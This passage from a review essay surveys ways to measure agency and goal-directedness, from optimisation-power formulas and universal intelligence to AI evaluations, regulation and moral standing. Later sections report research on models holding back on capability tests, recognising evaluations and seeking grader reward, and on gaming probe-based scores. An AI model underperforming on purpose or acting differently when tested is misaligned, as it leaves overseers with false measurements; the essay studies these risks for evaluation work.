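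In this one environment, plasticity happens to equal MEG for all five mice, but the two differ for a sixth mouse, which always chooses the door to the right of the lit one (or the first door, if the last is lit). The light completely determines its choice, so its plasticity is 3 bits. But it never gets the cheese the experimenter assumed it wanted; its MEG toward cheese is 0.19 and its optimisation power is zero. If the experimenter instead measured it against the goal of choosing the door to the right of the lit one, it would score 3 on every measure.

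### Why better formulas run into trouble

The random mouse's 0.375 bits look like credit for luck. *Optimisation Measures* asks whether any formula could avoid such results and lists six formal requirements. The score should change smoothly as the probabilities and utilities change. It should stay the same if every utility is multiplied by a positive number, or if a constant is added to every utility. It should be zero when expected utility is the same as it would have been anyway, and it should rise whenever expected utility rises. If a system tosses a coin to choose between two strategies, its score should be the average of theirs.

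The essay proves that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility with a different zero and unit. In the eight-door task, for example, subtracting the random mouse's success rate from each mouse's own gives the perfect mouse 0.875, the random one 0, and the always-wrong one −0.125. These scores are sensible, but they add no information to the success rates. The essay also has a seventh, informal requirement, that a measure be interesting, and concludes that the first six probably rule this out.

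Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six. It fails one of them because it depends only on how outcomes are ranked, not on how much they differ in value. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A system that always gets 3 has an optimisation power of log₂ (3/2), or 0.58 bits. One that gets 0 half the time and 4 half the time has a higher average optimisation power, 0.79 bits, even though its average utility is only 2.

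Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the essay also describes, gives up the averaging requirement. It scores performance by the smallest disturbance to the usual outcomes that would be enough to do at least this well. The essay measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and depends on which one comes first. As written, the formula gives the perfect mouse an infinite score, because a random mouse sometimes misses and the perfect mouse never does. Swapping the two sets of probabilities in the part of the formula that covers improvements gives 3 bits for the perfect mouse, 0.60 for the one that is right half the time and −0.19 for the one that is always wrong. These scores match MEG's, with a minus sign added for doing worse than chance. This agreement between two approaches developed for different reasons is some reason to take the numbers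 seriously for a fixed task with a known goal.

### Adding up every task

A score for choosing doors doesn't show how a mouse would do at anything else. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while the chess computer Deep Blue would need reprogramming. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use this example to argue that a measure of intelligence should cover as many environments as possible. They define the intelligence of a policy π as

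Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could describe and whose total reward can't exceed 1. *V*(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do well on average only if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

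The weights strongly affect the scores. Suppose, for example, that the only environments are a maze that takes 2 bits to describe, a game that takes 3 and a market that takes 10. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that is perfect in the maze and useless elsewhere scores 0.25, about twice the 0.126 scored by an agent that is useless in the maze but perfect in the other two. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this bias toward simple environments because almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer.

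The length of a description also depends on the programming language. In a language that suits markets, the market might take 2 bits to describe and the maze 10. The first agent's score would fall to 0.001 and the second's would rise to 0.375, which reverses their order.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this problem has no natural limit. For any policy that a computer can carry out, some choice of language brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. They choose a language that gives a very short description to an environment that stops all reward forever as soon as the agent departs from that policy. AIXI, an ideal planner, scores highest when its own assumptions set the weights, but with such a language it can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure "entirely subjective". Hibbard (2008) had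 already proved a "no free lunch" result for a finite version of the measure, which means that no agent beats another on average if no kind of environment gets special treatment. He argued that the measure needs a restriction on the language to be unbiased.

Even if everyone agreed on a language, two problems would remain. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that computers can only approach the true score in the limit, so any practical test has to approximate it. The measure also has no meaningful zero for agency. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. An agent that does nothing gets that reward, so its score is above zero. This matters less for a measure of intelligence, which is what they set out to define, but it means the score can't be read as an amount of agency.

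### One number or a profile

The best case for a single number is that the parts of agency may be correlated. Chai and Railton describe seven capacities that support one another: representing the environment, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. If systems that were good at one of these were usually good at the rest, a single score could summarise them all, much as psychologists use a general factor to summarise people's results on different mental tests. Researchers could test this by measuring many systems. But a score that worked for animals might fail for machines, because an engineer can build a powerful planner that learns nothing.

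*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a single number for agency. It describes an ideally agentic objective as a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a term for the goals of any optimisers inside the system. To score a system, one converts this ideal and the system's own objective into reward functions, puts both in a standard form, and measures the distance between them. A smaller distance means more agency.

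The standard form has the advantage of removing arbitrary differences in units. But Kapelko leaves the three weights open and allows that others may choose a different ideal. Changing the weights moves the ideal, so it can change which of two systems is closer. Distance also doesn't show direction, so an objective with too much curiosity could get the same score as one with too little.

Chai and Railton prefer to give each agent a profile. They treat each of their seven capacities as a dimension and each agent as a point in the resulting space, because forms of agency above the most basic are "hard to categorize on a single scale". A sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner both have low but different profiles. The larva can't plan, but it can find a place on a reef to settle. The vacuum learns a map of the room as it moves around and switches itself on when there is enough dust.

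This is more informative than two similar scores would be, and it explains why people disagree about such cases. But problems of measurement remain. Goal-directedness is one of the seven dimensions, and measures of it can conflict, as they did for the mice. The dimensions also overlap, since estimating an action's value requires both representation and goals. The list is also open to dispute. *Decomposing Agency* divides agency into four parts: goals, the ability to carry things out, awareness of the situation, and planning. It adds that different parties can supply different parts, as when a company hires management consultants. A profile of the company would then depend on whether the consultants count as part of it.

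A ladder is a compromise between a number and a profile. One version has six rungs. On the first, a system does what worked for its ancestors, like a bacterium with a fixed swimming rule. On the second, it repeats what has worked for itself, and on the third, it copies what has worked for others like it. On the fourth, it imagines the results of different plans and picks the best. On the fifth, it learns from experience how to think, such as how long to spend on a plan, and on the sixth, it can also learn this by imitation or imagination.

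Each rung lets a system cope with more situations, though it usually takes more computation. But systems can skip rungs. AlphaZero searches ahead, as on the fourth rung, although it had nobody to copy. People who have tried to use the ladder have also disagreed about whether most humans belong around the fourth rung or on the sixth. Five-level scales for AI products, such as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, are easier to apply because they rate only how little a user needs to be involved.

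### Whether profiles can be ordered

We can rank some profiles without weighting the dimensions. One agent ranks above another if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. A healthy adult human ranks above a sponge larva on most lists of dimensions. López-Díaz and Gershenson's ordering of cell diagrams worked similarly, and it also left some pairs unranked.

With seven dimensions, this rule may leave most pairs unranked. If the dimensions were independent and there were no ties, a given agent would beat another on all seven in 1 of 128 comparisons. Either agent could be the winner, so the rule would rank 1 pair in 64. The capacities are probably somewhat positively correlated, which would raise this figure, but each additional independent dimension would halve it.

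Leike and Hutter prove that if every environment that a computer could describe counts as a separate dimension, no policy ranks above any other in this way. Wherever two policies act differently, some environment rewards the first one's action and punishes the second's. Even a policy of always doing nothing is unbeaten, because some environments reward doing nothing. A profile can therefore rank anything only if someone chooses a limited list of dimensions.

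Counting wins doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we compare a Go program, a robot vacuum and a bacterium on three capacities, with these invented rankings:

| Capacity | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Go program | Vacuum | Bacterium |
| Sensing its surroundings | Vacuum | Bacterium | Go program |
| Independence from people | Bacterium | Go program | Vacuum |

The Go program beats the vacuum on two of the three capacities, the vacuum beats the bacterium on two, and the bacterium beats the Go program on two, so these comparisons don't put the three in a single order.

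Adding up weighted scores never produces a circular ranking, but the result depends on the weights. If the Go program gets 9 points for planning and 2 for sensing, and the vacuum gets 3 and 6, the Go program ranks higher, 11 to 9. If sensing counts double, the vacuum ranks higher, 15 to 13. Adding scores also assumes that a point of planning is worth a definite amount of sensing, and we can't establish that amount just by ranking the systems on each capacity.

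Similar systems are much easier to compare. If a new robot vacuum learns its map in half the time and is otherwise the same as the old one, it ranks higher on any scale that counts learning, however the capacities are weighted. To decide whether the vacuum is more of an agent than a sponge larva, we have to choose which capacities matter and how much, and that choice depends on the purpose of the comparison.

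## What a measure of agency would be used for

Researchers want to measure agency mainly to get a warning when an AI system pursues a dangerous goal, to set legal limits on such systems, and to help judge the moral standing of artificial systems and lab-grown nerve tissue. A measure used for warnings has to detect dangerous goals that nobody thought to test for. One used for legal limits has to work even when a company would prefer a different score. A judgement about moral standing has to depend on something that matters morally, and it isn't obvious that agency does.

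### Detecting a goal without naming it

To compute MEG, an observer has to propose a goal or search for one, which is hard with a large AI system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead trained a classifier to recognise the kind of policy that goals tend to produce. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy π is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it:

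*G*(π) = *P*(π | random reward) / *P*(π | random policy)

If both methods are equally likely at the start, *G* equals *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that π came from a random reward. If a classifier estimates *p* at 0.8, *G* is 4. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because an agent has to look further ahead to earn them.

Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always stay put. Half the policies were optimal for some reward and half were random. Whether a policy stayed put was the best clue to which kind it was. The policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and kept more states within reach, which earlier work had linked to seeking power.

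They then fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token (a word or part of a word), and others from their errors on only one or ten random tokens per text, as a rough analogue of sparse reward. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations for one set of problems put the three kinds of model in the right order on another set, so it had detected a trace of the training method. This is weak evidence about goals, because a model that learns from one token per text doesn't necessarily look further ahead than one that learns from all of them. A better check would use models known to pursue distant goals.

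### Separating effort from ability

A model that fails a task may be unable to do it or may not be using the abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates these with the formula

GD = (actual score − random score) / (potential score − random score)

The potential score is what the model would get on average if it used its abilities fully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's potential is 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that was worse at measuring blocks and had a potential of only 16.5 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

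Everitt and colleagues estimated potential by testing parts of a task separately. In the tower task, a model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. They first recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated which blocks it would choose if it made errors of the same size while building a tower. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes despite random slips and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

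They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, which lowered its goal-directedness (GD) score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of its potential.

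The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that GD reflects a lasting trait. All eight are far behind today's models, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

The method's main weakness is that it estimates ability from test scores, so a model that held back on every test could seem fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues assume that models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks. If the model in the example measured carelessly in the subtask too, its estimated potential might be 16.5 cm, and its GD would rise from 0.75 to 1.

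A model can also fail because it is mistaken about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined this by having GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, cross a grid to reach a goal square. On grids 7 squares wide, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but when there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its bad moves went toward the key.

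Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. These look like the errors of an agent that is heading for the goal but has misjudged where things are. Some of these matches could be luck, since several moves are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid somewhat better than the reconstructed one. Altering activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, so they have not yet shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

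### When nobody tried the right goal

Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They acknowledge that training may have given it competing aims, such as keeping its answers short. A low score could mean the model is not very goal-directed, or that it is pursuing something else. The second possibility matters more if the measure is meant to warn of danger, because the tester is unlikely to have put a dangerous goal in the prompt.

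Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for goals that models might have of their own. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

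Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the model's higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred those entries 76.8 per cent of the time, so the test could detect extra effort. A clearly harmful prize also affected the entries, which won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no prize.

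Consistent choices are therefore not enough to show that a model has a goal it will work for. But this experiment covered only four kinds of writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences did predict what they advised about donations and which requests they refused.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between what models report and what they do. Five models rated their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. They tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher and to do them better, with an average correlation of 0.33 between ratings given beforehand and overall performance. This correlation may partly reflect ability, since models gave high ratings to coding and low ones to tasks like counting to a billion, which they would do badly however hard they tried. Telling a model that its task was meaningless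 lowered both its rating and its performance. That is better evidence of a link, though the model may have taken the remark as a hint about how much work to do.

The best response to the problem of untested goals is to treat a high score for a dangerous goal as a reason to investigate, but never to treat a low score as proof that a system is safe. A low score applies only to the goals and situations that someone has tested.

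### Models that notice a test

A model with a goal its developers would dislike has a reason to behave well if it recognises that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a method that may help, which changes what a model believes about the consequences of its actions. Kenton and colleagues look for agents by changing the consequences themselves.

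The researchers wanted to know whether models aim at whatever they think their grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores a model's answers in training. Suppose the researchers convince a model that the grader rewards a certain style of code, and the model starts using it. The model might be seeking a high score, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers train the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one thing and the users or developers want another. The model already holds these beliefs when the test begins, so the prompt doesn't need to mention them.

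The researchers add that the same approach could measure many other dispositions that are hard to test because models notice when someone is evaluating them. An ordinary prompt gives a model less reason to suspect a test, but a model that did suspect one could still side with the user to seem trustworthy. The method also depends on the model believing the documents, and on the researchers guessing which two aims to set against each other.

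### Limits in law

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators limit agency directly, so that a highly intelligent system could still have little of it. They point out that the usual benchmarks for AI agents count completed tasks, which mixes the two. Their own definition has three parts:

- **Preference rigidity:** how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever each task requires.
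- **Independent operation:** how far it proceeds without asking anyone.
- **Goal persistence:** how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails.

They would measure these inside the model with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations that researchers train to predict some property. Chen and colleagues had used such probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user, such as the user's age. Boddy and Joseph would use one probe to read each part of agency and another to find a direction *v* in which to push the activations *h*:

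*h* ← *h* + α*v*

A controller would adjust α until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1. They call these controls "agency sliders".

With such measurements, regulators could require tests before release, as they require crash tests for cars, and set stricter limits in sensitive fields. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency, and the law could cap the agency of all systems. A single total would not be enough, because Boddy and Joseph want different settings for different jobs. For example, a system that runs critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and little independence, but high persistence to make it reliable.

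They have not yet tested the sliders, and they do not fully separate agency from intelligence. They describe independent operation as making "reasonable assumptions" and persistence as adapting one's strategy, both of which take ability. Reading a property may also be easier than controlling it. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of squares on a medium-sized grid, while the small network identified 75.7 per cent. A trait like persistence may be easier to read and change than a map, and Chen and colleagues' success gives some reason to hope so.

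Legal responsibility often depends on what someone intended, but an AI system can cause harm through a series of actions that no human chose or foresaw. To address this, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating systems from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. The average would place a system in one of five levels, with more oversight required at higher levels.

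The average can hide the most important differences between systems. A system that scores 2 on everything averages 2.0, and so does one that scores 4 on volition and commitment, 1 on purpose and coherence, and 0 on foresight. Both are at Level 2, but the second acts on its own initiative and persists without foreseeing the results. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest special restrictions for systems with this combination, so a regulator would need the five separate scores. They present the test as an unvalidated proposal and warn that systems might perform differently under evaluation than in use.

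Once a score has legal consequences, companies have a reason to game it. A company that wanted a low score could switch off a system's memory during the test, or train the model until the probe gave a low reading. Boddy and Joseph argue that activations are harder to fake than outputs. This may be true of a model that controls only its outputs, but its developer can change the activations through training. Regulators could make gaming harder by keeping some tests secret and testing the product as customers use it.

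Everitt and colleagues worry about the opposite kind of gaming, in which developers train models to score high and make them more dangerous. They published anyway because they think the benefit of understanding the risk clearly outweighs this concern, and because developers already have plenty of incentives to make models more goal-directed.

### What the rating scales rate

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates AI systems on seven dimensions, including memory across sessions, social initiative and forming goals. Each rating runs from 0, for a system that does nothing in that dimension without direct input, to 5, for one that sets and revises its own goals. Every system gets an "Active" rating for when it is working with a user and an "Ambient" rating for when it is idle. To get an Ambient rating of 4, a system must keep producing activity from its own internal state after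 all prompts, schedules and outside events are removed.

| System | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Presgraves did all the ratings and also developed the companion program Airi, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Airi's ratings come from about eleven months of use, while the others rely mostly on documentation and are provisional.

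Airi's high Ambient average also depends on how the rater classifies its timer. The timer wakes Airi at intervals, but Presgraves treats it as background because what Airi does next depends on its internal state. A rater who disagreed would cap the affected ratings at 2. If the cap applied to all six of Airi's Ambient 4s, its average would fall to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's.

The two averages rank some systems in opposite orders. For example, Siri is ahead of ChatGPT when active and behind it when idle. Presgraves therefore never combines the two averages, and considers the separate ratings more informative than either. An Ambient rating alone would also be a poor warning of danger, because a system that does nothing between tasks can still do harm during a task.

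*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of existing ways to evaluate AI agents, covers a greater variety. Its five headings are environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence. These come from *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), in which Bent introduced the term "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has features commonly associated with agents.

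Levels under the same heading measure different things. For autonomy, one scale rates how many tasks a system can do without oversight, another the system's role (from tool to independent agent), and a third the user's role (from operator to observer). One measure of goal-directed behaviour is the share of tasks completed, which mixes agency with ability. A measure of how well a system chooses its tools appears under both goal-directed behaviour and environmental interaction.

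A Level 4 on one scale is therefore a poor guide to the level on another. A coding tool that can divide a difficult project into many subgoals might be at Level 4 for goal complexity, but at Level 1 for the user's role if its designers made it wait for approval before every action. Lassiter and Bent's catalogue is useful to someone who already knows which property they want to measure, but its levels can't be combined into a single measure of agency.

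### Moral standing

Kagan and colleagues want the same terms to apply to any two systems that process information in the same way, even if one is software and the other is nerve cells in a dish. They add that sharing a description doesn't give the two systems the same moral status. One of their concerns is that people will credit a system with responsibilities, or with interests that deserve protection, merely because it behaves like an agent.

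Behaviour can also make a system seem less capable of agency than it is. Kagan and colleagues point out that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency when its body can't carry out intended actions. Nerve cells in a dish can do only what their connections to the outside allow, so a behavioural test might miss much of what they could do. This is a good reason to look at internal processing, as Kagan and colleagues do. But their condition, that the way a system processes information must change with experience, is only necessary for agency, so it could at most show that a system is not an agent.

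Agency may also be the wrong property to measure when deciding what has moral standing. A newborn baby clearly has moral standing, though it can do very little in pursuit of a goal, and a company can pursue profit effectively without being able to suffer. Chiappetta, Mahari and Presgraves all say that their ratings do not show that a system is conscious or a person.

A measure designed to warn of danger could rank systems in the opposite order from one designed to assess moral standing. Kagan and colleagues discuss artificial agents that seek out the widest range of actions and situations they can, and that can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward. They suggest the exploring agents could be said to have more agency because they have more flexibility and choice. The reward-maximisers would probably score higher on a test for the single-minded pursuit of a goal.
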